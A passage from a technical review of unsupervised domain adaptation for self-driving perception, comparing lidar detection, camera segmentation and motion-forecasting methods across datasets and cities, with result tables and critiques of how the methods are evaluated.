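where p is class confidence, u is predicted IoU and φ is a weight between 0 and 0.5. With φ = 0.5, a pole with a predicted IoU of 0.8 but a pedestrian confidence of 0.2 scores 0.5 and no longer becomes a pseudo-label.

ST3D++ also keeps training on labelled source scans alongside the pseudo-labelled target scans. The correct source labels counteract some of the pseudo-label errors and provide harder examples. But the two sets of scans have different statistics, and simply mixing them lowered the car score on KITTI from 73.4 to 68.1. Normalizing the network's internal features separately for each dataset raised it to 74.6. For cyclists, self-training on target scans alone scored 53.5, and adding source scans with separate normalization raised this to 60.8. These tests also used KITTI's average object sizes.

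### Where the gap closes

The next table gives 3D AP for SECOND-IoU without target size information. The IoU threshold is 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The last column shows how much of the transfer gap ST3D++ closes.

| Pair | Class | Source-only | ST3D | ST3D++ | Target-trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | Car | 27.5 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 83% |
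| | Pedestrian | 43.1 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 41.3 | No gap |
| | Cyclist | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.4 | 60.3 | 58% |
| Waymo to Lyft | Car | 54.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 39% |
| | Pedestrian | 33.4 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 39.2 | 36% |
| | Cyclist | 28.9 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 54% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | Car | 17.2 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 34.9 | 21% |
| | Pedestrian | 5.0 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 28% |
| | Cyclist | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 24% |
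| nuScenes to KITTI | Car | 17.9 | 54.1 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 80% |
| | Pedestrian | 34.6 | 42.6 | 44.0 | 41.3 | Over 100% |
| | Cyclist | 11.1 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 60.3 | 26% |

The car results on KITTI are impressive, but they are measured against a weak target-trained detector. KITTI's training set is small, and for pedestrians even the source-only detector from Waymo beats the one trained on KITTI. To save memory and time, the ST3D experiments also used a coarse grid and left out a common technique that pastes labelled objects into other scans. With a finer grid and this technique, the target-trained detector scored 81.9 for cars. ST3D++ closes 70% of the gap between the Waymo source-only detector and this stronger one, rather than 83%. The same settings might also improve the adapted detector, so the true share could lie between these figures.

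Gains are smaller on Lyft, partly because better pseudo-labels can't make up for the roadside cars missing from its labels. Pseudo-labels also follow the source dataset's rules about which objects to label and how tightly to draw the boxes.

On nuScenes, ST3D++ reaches only 8.9 for pedestrians and 4.8 for cyclists. Even the target-trained detector does poorly, because a nuScenes scan averages about 25,000 points, compared with 160,000 in Waymo. Yang and colleagues explain that a detector trained on dense scans has low confidence in sparse regions, so it produces too few good pseudo-labels. The car scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5 support this explanation, with the source-only detector at 37.6, ST3D at 39.0 and the target-trained detector at 58.9. Slightly wrong box sizes can't account for most of that gap. Many cars are missed altogether, so they provide no pseudo-labels for the next round.

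Adapting from sparse to dense scans works much better for cars. Combining five successive nuScenes scans before training raises the ST3D++ car score on KITTI further, from 62.4 to 68.2, but lowers the pedestrian score from 44.0 to 27.9, probably because people change shape as they walk.

### Later methods and the data they need

Early methods usually trained a separate detector for each class. *Revisiting Domain-Adaptive 3D Object Detection by Reliable, Diverse and Class-balanced Pseudo-Labeling* (Chen, Luo et al., 2023) showed that ST3D loses accuracy when one detector has to learn all classes. The paper's method, ReDB, checks each initial pseudo-label by copying the object's points into a source scan and detecting it again, and drops the label if the two boxes don't agree. It also favours objects with unusual shapes and inserts equal numbers of each class into the training scans. The inserted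 objects are labelled source objects at first, and pseudo-labelled ones gradually replace them. Chen and colleagues adapted two detectors from nuScenes to KITTI and report 3D mAP gains of 20.66% and 23.15% over earlier methods. The copying test can catch labels that depend on the surroundings, but a label will still pass if the detector makes the car too long in both scans.

Other methods try to reduce the effect of sparse scans. DTS, the method in *Density-Insensitive Unsupervised Domain Adaption on 3D Object Detection* (2023), randomly varies the number of lidar beams during training. *Pseudo Label Refinery for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Cross-dataset 3D Object Detection* (2024) removes the points of unreliable objects or replaces those objects with confidently detected ones. It closed 18% to 82% of the 3D gap for cars across six tests.

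*Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2026) presents MMAssist, which uses camera images to supplement the lidar. A pretrained network extracts image features of each object, and a vision-language model describes the object. The lidar detector is then trained so that its features for the object match both the image and the text. The idea is that photographs and descriptions of cars can link the datasets because they differ less between them than lidar scans do.

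MMAssist also runs an image detector, estimates 3D boxes from its results and adds those at least 30 m away to the pseudo-labels. This can recover cars that the lidar detector missed. For a PointPillars detector adapted from Waymo to KITTI, adding these boxes raised 3D AP from 24.6 to 27.9 for cars 30 to 60 m away and made almost no difference closer to the vehicle. Once trained, the detector needs only lidar.

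*SimFuse3D* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses pseudo-labels that are in the right place but contain too few points or include points from the background. It finds a similar labelled object in the source data, rotates it to match the viewing direction and replaces the pseudo-label's points with the object's. The new box takes its dimensions from the source object. Pseudo-labels without a good match keep their original points, but those with low confidence have less influence on how the detector learns to place and size boxes. The method was designed mainly for transfer between cars, drones and four-legged robots, but it also improves transfer from nuScenes to KITTI.

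The table compares 3D AP for cars with PV-RCNN. All the adaptation methods use labelled source scans and unlabelled target scans.

| Method | Additional information | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | None | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| ST3D | None | 70.9 | 23.0 |
| ST3D with statistical normalization | Average target car size | 72.9 | 23.7 |
| DTS | None | 71.8 | 26.2 |
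| SimFuse3D | None | 76.2 | Not reported |
| MMAssist | Matching camera images, pretrained image and language models | 78.1 | 27.0 |
| Target-trained | Target labels | 82.5 | 38.6 |

MMAssist closes 90% of the gap when adapting from nuScenes to KITTI, but only 32% from Waymo to nuScenes. Five years of work have therefore improved results far more on the easier pair than on the harder one.

The methods also differ in when they need the source data. ST3D uses it only for the initial training, whereas ST3D++ and SimFuse3D keep using labelled source scans during adaptation. Lin and colleagues point out that methods that use image data aren't equivalent to lidar-only ones, and their comparison doesn't include MMAssist.

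Published scores for the same method can differ by more than one method improves on another. For adaptation from nuScenes to KITTI, Lin and colleagues list ST3D at 50.2 without target car sizes and 70.9 with them. The original ST3D paper reports 70.9 without them and 72.9 with them. The matching 70.9 suggests a mislabelled row, although a different implementation could explain the 50.2. A lead of a few points over ST3D means little unless both methods ran with the same code and the same information about the target dataset.

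ST3D is still in use. *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (January 2026) used it to adapt the detector PV-RCNN++ to unlabelled scans from a new platform, with pseudo-label thresholds that varied by class.

### Target labels used for tuning and stopping

A method that trains without target labels can still depend on them if researchers use them to choose its settings. ST3D compared thresholds by the detector's scores on labelled KITTI scans. Raising the upper threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered the car score from 73.4 to 66.2, because too few pseudo-labels remained. A company without labels in its new city couldn't make that comparison. ST3D++ also uses different values of the weight φ for different dataset pairs.

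Tuning doesn't explain all of the gains. *ST3D* also reports results on five other dataset pairs with unchanged settings. Scores improved on every pair, and the share of the gap closed ranged from 13% (Lyft to nuScenes) to 75% (Lyft to KITTI). These results are probably a better guide to what a company can expect in a new place than those on the pairs used to develop the method.

If a company can label some target scans, using them to check settings may be worth more than training on them. *Density-Insensitive Unsupervised Domain Adaption on 3D Object Detection* reports a score of 66.6 when adapting from nuScenes to KITTI without target labels, 67.6 with 10% of them and 72.4 with 50%, compared with 73.5 for the target-trained detector. The first 10%, about 370 scans, added only one point, whereas a poor threshold lowered ST3D's score by seven. The experiments used different methods and source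 datasets, so the comparison is rough.

Deciding when to stop training raises the same problem, especially in source-free adaptation, where the source scans are no longer available, for instance because a supplier provided a trained detector without its training recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Mean Teacher for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptive 3D Object Detection* (2021) starts from a detector trained with randomly resized objects and repeatedly updates its pseudo-labels on the target scans. A mean teacher is a second copy of the network whose weights are a moving average of the first one's, which makes its pseudo-labels more stable. Without source scans, though, training has no correct labels to counteract errors in the pseudo-labels.

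*Train Till You Drop* (2024) studied source-free adaptation for lidar segmentation and found that performance can get worse as training continues. Researchers often avoid this by using target labels to decide when to stop, although those labels are supposed to be unavailable. *Train Till You Drop* proposes a stopping rule that doesn't need labels and also uses it to choose other settings. Training for a fixed time, as ST3D does with its 30 epochs, avoids relying on target labels only if nobody chose that time by looking at target scores.

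### Repeated drives past the same place

Most filters for pseudo-labels rely on the detector's own judgement. You, Phoo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Adaptation from Repeated Traversals for Autonomous Driving*, instead compare several drives along the same road. A wall is there every time, but a car usually isn't. For each lidar point, they count the nearby points recorded on each drive and calculate

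persistence = −Σ P(t) log P(t) ÷ log T

where P(t) is the share of those points from drive t and T is the number of drives. Suppose there are four drives. If each contributes 10 points, the persistence is 1, which suggests a fixed object. If all 40 come from one drive, it is 0, which suggests something that moved. If two drives contribute 20 each, it is 0.5.

The method removes a box if about 80% or more of its points have a persistence above 0.5. When the detector labels a low-persistence point as background, training pushes it to propose an object there, which helps it learn from some of the objects that ordinary pseudo-labels miss. However, a car parked in the same spot on every drive still looks like background, and the method needs accurate vehicle positions to line up the scans.

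Repeated drives can't reveal a wrong box size, so You and colleagues also limit the number of pseudo-labels per class, based on how often each class appears in the source data. The limit removes some remaining false detections but relies on traffic being similar in both places. In a city with many more scooters than the source city, it could discard correct scooter labels.

Yurong You and colleagues adapted PointRCNN from KITTI to Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto and to Ithaca-365, a dataset from Ithaca, New York. They used the same settings for both and took Lyft's training and test scans from different places. For some object categories, the adapted detector outperformed one trained on target labels. A follow-up, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Self-Driving from Past Traversal Features* (2023), gives the detector features computed from past drives as additional input and needs little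 tuning.

### Changing the city but not the lidar

All these detection results come from adapting detectors from one dataset to another. A method that closes 80% of the performance gap between two datasets may mostly be correcting for a different lidar or different labelling rules rather than a different city.

Researchers have tested how segmentation models adapt between the American and Singaporean parts of nuScenes, which were recorded with the same lidar. *LiOn-XA* uses 15,695 scans from the United States and 15,364 from Singapore, and sets aside 2,929 of the Singapore scans for testing. *UniDA3D* (2022) combines camera and lidar predictions. Its mIoU in Singapore rose from 68.5 without adaptation to 72.8 after it selected the most useful source scenes and received labels for 5% of the target data. Many of the American scenes it selected showed narrow roads, so the method apparently responded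 to a real difference in street layout. But some of the improvement may come from adapting to darkness, because the Singapore recordings include more night scenes.

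## Camera models in a city without labelled images

Camera images capture much more information about shop signs, paint and wall colour than lidar scans do, so camera models can lose accuracy in a new city even if its vehicles and streets have familiar shapes. Most research on recovering this accuracy without labels concerns semantic segmentation, because labelling every pixel of an image is slow.

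### What a German segmenter loses abroad

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *No More Discrimination*, tested a Cityscapes-trained segmenter on street images from four other cities. Its mIoU was 64.6% in Frankfurt, but 38.2% in Rome, 39.2% in Tokyo, 38.5% in Rio de Janeiro and 35.1% in Taipei. They point out that scooters and signboards attached to buildings are common in Taipei but uncommon in Frankfurt.

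They also observed that the loss grew with a city's distance from Frankfurt, but their scores don't support this. The score is higher in Tokyo, more than 9,000 km from Frankfurt, than in Rome, about 1,000 km away. Tokyo, Rio and Taipei are almost equally far from Frankfurt, so distance can't explain the differences between their scores either.

The transfer gap gives the idea slightly more support. To estimate what was attainable in each city, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the segmenter on 90 labelled local images and tested it on 10 others, repeating this until they had used all 100 for testing. Measured against this reference, the transfer gap is 5.6 points in Rome and 9 to 11 points in the other cities. However, fine-tuning on 90 images gives a weak reference. In Rome, it lowered the IoU for buses from 30.4 to 10.6.

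Chen and colleagues describe Frankfurt as the city the segmenter was trained on, but the standard Cityscapes split uses it for validation. ShayManor's *gtFine_trainvaltest*, a copy of the training folder on Hugging Face, lists 18 cities, and Frankfurt is not one of them. Dataset Ninja's *Cityscapes Dataset* lists 267 images for Frankfurt, 174 for Münster and 59 for Lindau, which add up to the 500 images in the validation set. If the segmenter had the usual training data, its score of 64.6 came from a city it had not been trained on, so familiar streets did not inflate the drop.

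Segmentation models seem to lose little accuracy in new German cities. Cordts and colleagues trained a segmenter on the 500 validation images and compared its scores on test cities of different sizes and in different regions. The scores varied by less than 1.5 points. The cities in the dataset are nearly all German, though, so this is weak evidence about other countries.

The Cityscapes score of 64.6 and the scores in the new cities probably cover different sets of classes. Cityscapes scores normally cover 19 classes, but Chen and colleagues labelled only 13 in the new cities. *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (Tsai, Hung and colleagues, 2018) lists a 13-class Cityscapes score of 73.8 for the network that Chen and colleagues used. Measured from 73.8, the drop is 35 to 39 points rather than 25 to 30.

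Only part of that drop comes from the change of city. Cityscapes images come from a camera behind a car's windscreen, but the images from the new cities come from Google Street View, so the camera and its position changed along with the streets. The annotators also changed.

### Aligning the features of two cities

To adapt the segmenter, Chen and colleagues collected 3,200 unlabelled Street View images from each city. They added a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell the source city from the target city. It receives the segmenter's internal features, which form a coarse grid over the image, and gives each grid cell n a probability pₙ of coming from the source. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to minimize

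L_D = −Σ log pₙ (over source cells) − Σ log(1 − pₙ) (over target cells)

and the segmenter then adjusts its features to minimize the same loss with source and target exchanged:

L_F = −Σ log(1 − pₙ) (over source cells) − Σ log pₙ (over target cells)

If the discriminator gives a cell from Rome a 0.1 probability of coming from Cityscapes, that cell adds 2.3 to the segmenter's loss. The addition falls to 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, which means the discriminator cannot distinguish the two sources. The segmenter also keeps training on labelled Cityscapes images, which stops it from making all features alike and therefore useless for segmentation. This global alignment raised mIoU by an average of 2.6 points across the four cities.

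Global alignment has a weakness when the cities contain different proportions of each class. The overall distribution of features z is a mixture over classes c:

p(z) = Σ p(c) · p(z | c)

If the class frequencies p(c) differ between the cities, the mixtures can match only if some of the class distributions p(z | c) also differ. Suppose sky fills 20% of the cells in the source city and 10% in the target city, where taller buildings hide it. Perfect alignment gives both cities the same features in the same proportions, so a segmenter that labels the source correctly will label 20% of the target cells as sky. At least half of those labels are wrong, so the IoU for sky can't exceed 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

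The results fit this explanation. Global alignment lowered the IoU for sky in all four cities, by between 4.8 points in Rome and 9.5 in Tokyo, although the average over all classes rose. Street View's different camera may have contributed.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a separate discriminator for each class, so that road is compared with road and sky with sky. Each target cell then needs a class, which without labels can only come from the segmenter itself. They used soft pseudo-labels, which keep the predicted probabilities instead of choosing one class. A cell predicted to be 70% road and 30% pavement influences both discriminators, but mainly the one for road. Class-wise alignment added 0.9 points on average. It can't correct confident mistakes, because a building cell misclassified as sky gets aligned with sky. In Rome, Rio and Tokyo, the IoU for sky fell slightly further.

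Street View also has older images of the same place, which Chen and colleagues used to improve the pseudo-labels. They matched pixels between two images taken at different times and divided each image into small regions of similar colour. A region with more than three matched pixels probably shows something fixed, so they set its probabilities for people and vehicles to zero and rescaled the rest. If the segmenter gave a region probabilities of 0.5 for building, 0.1 for traffic sign and 0.4 for bus, they would become 0.83, 0.17 and 0. This can correct a wall mistaken for a bus, but not a shop sign mistaken for a traffic sign, because both signs are fixed.

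These static-object priors added another 0.6 points according to the paper's text, or 0.7 according to its city scores. The table shows mIoU after each addition.

| City | Source-only | Global alignment | Class-wise alignment added | Static-object priors added | Fine-tuned on local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 38.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Rio | 38.5 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 49.1 |
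| Tokyo | 39.2 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 46.4 |

The full method closes 84% of the gap in Rome and about 40% in the other three cities. The gains from the two later additions are too small to be certain. In Taipei, the IoU for motorcycles fell from 25.5 with global alignment to 16.2 with class-wise alignment, then rose to 26.5 with the priors. mIoU averages 13 classes, so a 10-point change in one class changes mIoU by 0.8 points, about as much as either addition contributed.

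### Aligning outputs and balancing pseudo-labels

Tsai and colleagues moved the discriminator from the segmenter's features to its output, a map of class probabilities for each pixel. They reasoned that streets in two cities may look different but have similar layouts, with road at the bottom, buildings at the sides and sky at the top. If the segmenter labels patches of a house front in Taipei as road, its output doesn't look like a normal street, and the discriminator can detect the difference. The output is also much simpler than the features, which makes training more stable.

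They compared both kinds of alignment on the same four cities with one network, ResNet-101.

| City | mIoU, source-only | mIoU, features aligned | mIoU, outputs aligned | Sky IoU, source-only | Sky IoU, features aligned | Sky IoU, outputs aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 50.9 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 92.5 | 79.6 | 93.1 |
| Rio | 48.2 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| Tokyo | 47.7 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 89.2 | 84.0 | 90.9 |
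| Taipei | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 | 92.1 | 81.2 | 91.7 |

Output alignment gained 2.8 points on average, and feature alignment gained 0.6. Feature alignment again made the labelling of sky worse, this time in three of the four cities, while output alignment left it almost unchanged. The objection about class frequencies applies in principle to outputs too, because a discriminator can still detect that Taipei's images contain more scooters than German ones.

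The choice of network mattered more than either kind of alignment. Without any adaptation, ResNet-101 scored 5 to 8 points higher in every city than the older network with the full method of Chen and colleagues. In Rome, it also scored 7 points higher than the older network fine-tuned on local labels.

Other work applied self-training, the loop already described for lidar detectors, to images. In segmentation, a single confidence threshold selects mostly road, sky and buildings, because networks are more confident about large, common classes. Riders and traffic signs rarely pass, so each round trains the network on fewer of them, and it may eventually stop predicting them. Class-balanced self-training, introduced in 2018, sets a separate threshold for each class. *CSCL* (2020), which combines this idea with a discriminator, starts by keeping the most confident 35% of the pixels predicted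 for each class and gradually raises the share to 50%. But if a class doesn't occur in the new city, every pseudo-label kept for it is wrong.

Balancing pseudo-labels worked about as well as aligning outputs. For ResNet-101 in Rome, *CSCL* lists 53.6 for class-balanced self-training and 53.8 for output alignment. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) changed the alignment to allow for different class frequencies. To make the problem harder, it removed every Tokyo image with a motorcycle, bicycle or rider.

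Progress on these four cities was slow and uneven. *Road Scenes Segmentation Across Different Domains by Disentangling Latent Representations* (2021) reached 56.2 in Rome, 52.3 in Rio and 50.0 in both Tokyo and Taipei, 2.2 to 5.2 points above its source-only model. The strongest competing method in Rome and Rio was not the strongest in Tokyo and Taipei, so a company could not assume that the best method for one new city would also be best for another. *Shallow Features Guide Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation at Class Boundaries* (2021) reported 60 in Rome and a gain of 7.8 points in Taipei.

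### Transformers and large pretrained models

DAFormer, published in 2022, combined self-training with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image. Its successor HRDA added high-resolution crops for small objects, and MIC trained the network to label parts of the image that it can't see. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, summarize the training loss of this family of methods as

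L = L_source + q · λ_T · L_target + q · λ_M · L_masked + λ_F · L_feature

L_source uses the labelled source images. L_target compares the network's predictions on target images with pseudo-labels from a mean teacher (a slowly changing copy of the network, as with lidar). The pseudo-labels are weighted by q, the share of target pixels on which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold. L_masked is computed with patches of the image hidden from the network but not from the teacher. If a patch covers the middle of a bus, the network has to infer the bus from its visible ends. L_feature keeps the features close to those the network learned in pretraining, and the λ factors weight the terms.

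The usual test for these methods is adapting a segmenter from GTA5, a set of video game images, to Cityscapes. Tsai and colleagues scored 42.4 on it in 2018, and MIC later scored 75.9. The improvement is large, but the test measures transfer from synthetic to real images. Much of the gain may come from learning how real asphalt and trees differ from rendered ones, which doesn't help a segmenter already trained on photographs of Germany.

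More recent segmenters start from vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on large image collections. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) combined self-training with DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained without labels. Englert and colleagues then tested whether adaptation still improves such a model. They used four sets of labelled source data to adapt it to unlabelled Cityscapes images, and compared the results with training on the source data alone.

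| Labelled source data | Kind | Source-only mIoU | Adapted mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | Synthetic | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | Synthetic | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| BDD | Real | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| BDD, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | Real | 83.0 | 82.7 |

A version trained on all the Cityscapes labels scored 85.0. The transfer gap is therefore 7.3 points when BDD, an American driving dataset, is the only source, and adaptation closes about a third of it. Adding two more real datasets as sources reduces the gap to 2 points without using any Cityscapes images, and adaptation then lowers the score slightly. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) also found that adaptation between real datasets adds little to a large pretrained model.

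Collecting more unlabelled images made little difference either. In the GTA5 test, adding Cityscapes's extra images changed the adapted score from 79.8 to 79.5. Labelling a few images helped more. After training on the three real datasets and 186 labelled Cityscapes images, the segmenter scored 84.7 with adaptation, the same as with all 2,975 labelled training images. Labelling those 186 images takes about 280 hours.

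Adaptation still protects against a poor choice of source data. When Englert and colleagues replaced UrbanSyn with another synthetic dataset, the source-only score fell by 3.8 points and the adapted score by only 0.7. They expect a similar benefit where the labelled data don't cover the target well. Cityscapes is a fairly easy target in this respect, and the result might be different for Taipei. Cityscapes shows clear weather in German and neighbouring cities, and worldwide collections of street photographs, such as Mapillary Vistas, probably include similar places.

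Recent segmentation papers rarely test one city against another. *TC-ADA* (2026), which uses the newer foundation model DINOv3, represents geographic change by adapting from Cityscapes to Mapillary Vistas, and relies on some labels from the target dataset. *MILE* (2026) trains on labelled images from Cityscapes, BDD and an Indian dataset in turn. After ordinary fine-tuning on each new dataset, the network scored lower there than one trained on that dataset alone, so earlier training on images from other countries did not help. Both papers compare whole datasets, which use different cameras, and Mapillary Vistas and BDD each cover many places.

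### Singapore's streets in Boston's style

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce CityTransfer-Bench, which tests models trained on the Singapore half of nuScenes on detection, map segmentation and planning in Boston. They call it the first benchmark of its kind, although *UniFusion* (2022) had already divided nuScenes by location and *DualCross* had adapted models from one nuScenes city to the other. CityTransfer-Bench separates the cities more cleanly than *UniFusion*, which put districts of Singapore on both sides of its split.

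CityGen creates new training images instead of aligning features. It takes a labelled moment from Singapore and projects the lane lines from the HD map and the 3D boxes of all road users into each camera's view. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, fills in the rest of the scene around these outlines. To give the scene Boston's style, a vision-language model describes the buildings, plants, light and signs in unlabelled Boston video, and these descriptions guide the diffusion model. Since every lane and vehicle stays in place, the Singapore labels still fit the new images.

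The detector, segmenter and planner train on these generated images and then on real ones from Singapore. The table gives the models' scores in Boston. Map segmentation labels the ground as seen from above, and NDS is a nuScenes score that combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. For the column with Singapore descriptions, Qian and colleagues gave the generator descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston.

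| Measure | Singapore only | CityGen with Singapore descriptions | CityGen | Both cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection mAP | 10.18 | 11.24 | 13.06 | 16.45 |
| Detection NDS | 28.05 | 32.01 | 33.95 | 34.82 |
| Map segmentation IoU | 43.47 | 46.12 | 50.84 | 76.01 |
| Planning L2 error (m) | 1.045 | 1.169 | 0.984 | 0.871 |
| Planned paths with a collision (%) | 0.442 | 0.436 | 0.350 | 0.373 |

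CityGen closes 46% of the gap to the both-city model in detection mAP, 23% in map segmentation and 35% in planning error. More than a third of the gains in detection mAP and map segmentation remain when the descriptions come from Singapore, so part of the benefit comes from more varied images and the rest from information about Boston. Two of the five other generators that Qian and colleagues tested, MagicDriveV2 and Panacea, instead lowered the map segmentation score to below 40.

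Qian and colleagues describe Boston as entirely unseen, but CityGen uses video from Boston, so it is unsupervised domain adaptation rather than domain generalization. The Singapore-only model had less information than CityGen. The generated images show Singapore's lanes with Boston's house fronts, and the cars still drive on the left, so the images can't supply Boston's road layout or traffic. This may be why so much of the gap in map segmentation remains.

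The both-city model is also a doubtful reference. It was trained on 28,130 samples, more than twice the 12,435 from Singapore, and they included Boston streets. Part of its map segmentation score of 76.01 may come from familiar streets, as with online mappers. Qian and colleagues say that they test on all Boston scenes. If this is literally true, many of the test images were also in the both-city model's training data.

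Even after training on both cities, the detector reaches an mAP of only 16.45, while SparseDrive, another camera-only model, scored 41.8 on the usual nuScenes split. The test scenes differ, but a gain of 2.88 points on such a weak detector may not carry over to one that works well.

CityGen's planner had a lower collision rate than the both-city model's, but this is more likely to be chance than a real advantage. When CityGen used only half of the real Singapore data, its collision rate fell further, to 0.333%, even though its L2 error rose from 0.984 to 1.116 m. Ordinary image augmentation, which doesn't imitate Boston, had a collision rate of 0.353%. Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point therefore can't show that Boston's style made the planner safer. CityGen's lower L2 error is better evidence that the style helped, since using Singapore descriptions raised it to 1.169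 m. However, L2 error is a weak indicator of safety.

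## Accuracy of motion forecasts in unseen cities

A motion forecaster that receives only tracks and a map makes larger errors in a new city, even when every road user's position is exactly right, because it has learned how people drive in the city where it was trained. Unfamiliar buildings and signs don't contribute to these errors because they aren't part of its input.

### Driving habits as a source of error

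A car's movement over the past few seconds rarely determines what it will do next. A forecasting model therefore also relies on patterns in its training data, such as how quickly cars pull away, how much room they leave, how tightly they turn and which lane they turn into.

Small differences in these habits add up over several seconds. Vasudevan and colleagues fitted a car-following formula to nuPlan and got a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² in Pittsburgh and 2.0 m/s² in Boston. At those constant rates, a car starting from a stop line travels 12 m in four seconds in Pittsburgh and 16 m in Boston. A forecaster that has learned the Boston rate would place a Pittsburgh car 4 m too far ahead, which is twice the 2 m threshold for a miss. Returning six paths avoids this error only if one of them matches the local habit.

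Speed seems to matter more than other simple differences between datasets. Westny and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts transfer error from their divergence measure and five simpler quantities: dataset size, mean speed, number of road users, mix of classes and length of the observed past. As they increased a penalty that removes weak predictors, mean speed stayed in the regression longest of the five. Their datasets include pedestrians and motorway traffic, though, so speed may matter less for transfer between two cities.

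### Three forecasters on three datasets

Feng and colleagues used UniTraj to train three forecasters on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion data, and tested each trained model on all three. The forecasters were AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). Each used two seconds of past movement and a map out to 100 m to predict six seconds of vehicle motion. The table gives brier-minFDE (final error plus a confidence penalty), where lower is better.

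| Forecaster | Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| MTR | Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| MTR | Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 3.06 | 4.68 | 7.16 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 3.69 | 2.38 | 4.80 |
| Wayformer | Waymo | 3.12 | 3.60 | 2.10 |
| AutoBot | nuScenes | 3.36 | 4.48 | 6.89 |
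| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
| AutoBot | Waymo | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

All three forecasters do best on each dataset when they have trained on that dataset. How much worse they do after training on another one depends heavily on the direction of transfer. MTR's transfer gap is 5.25 from nuScenes to Waymo (7.38 − 2.13) but only 0.24 from Waymo to nuScenes (3.10 − 2.86). Waymo's training set has 1.8 million trajectories and nuScenes's has only 32,000, but size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Waymo still transferred best when Feng and colleagues made the training sets equally large. Waymo's data are also more varied, with about twice the share of turns and fewer vehicles whose path a simple extrapolation predicts well.

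Which of two forecasters is more accurate can depend on whether they were trained on the dataset used to test them. On Argoverse 2, MTR has a lower error than AutoBot when both are trained on that dataset (2.08 against 2.51), but a higher error when both are trained on Waymo's data (3.63 against 3.23).

*RetroMotion* (2025) presents a newer forecaster that predicts each road user's motion separately, then adjusts the forecasts of interacting pairs to each other. After training on Waymo's data, it scored 3.51 on Argoverse 2, between AutoBot and the other two. Its miss rate was 31%, compared with 40% to 45% for the Waymo-trained UniTraj models and 30% for an MTR trained on Argoverse 2. But its minFDE was 2.84 m, while the MTR's was 1.68 m. So RetroMotion gets within 2 m about as often as the MTR trained on Argoverse 2, but its misses are probably much larger.

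On V2X-Seq, a Chinese dataset, RetroMotion had a miss rate of 21% over five seconds, compared with 34% for Wayformer. Measuring the transfer gap would also require scores for models trained on V2X-Seq.

Feng and colleagues gave their datasets the same coordinates, map spacing and input features, but the datasets still differ in tracking and labelling. Both studies also pool Argoverse 2's six cities, so their results can't show whether, for example, Miami is harder than Detroit for a model trained elsewhere.

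### Three cities in one dataset

To avoid these differences, Feng and colleagues took 10,000 nuPlan samples each from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. They trained AutoBot on one city at a time and tested it in all three. The scores are again brier-minFDE.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
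| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Pittsburgh-trained AutoBot's error rises from 2.4 in Pittsburgh to 3.5 in Singapore, an increase of 1.1. The transfer gap is 1.4, because it compares the 3.5 with the 2.1 error of an AutoBot trained in Singapore. The increase from the Pittsburgh score understates this gap by 0.3 because locally trained AutoBots have lower error in Singapore than in Pittsburgh.

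The smallest transfer gap is 0.5, for the model trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Boston. The largest is 2.5, for the model trained in Singapore and tested in Pittsburgh, where its error is twice that of the local model. The confidence penalty can account for at most 1 of any gap, so at least 1.5 m of the largest gap comes from misplaced paths. However, if a city's training and test samples share streets, the local models' scores may be too good and the gaps too large.

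### How much traffic side explains

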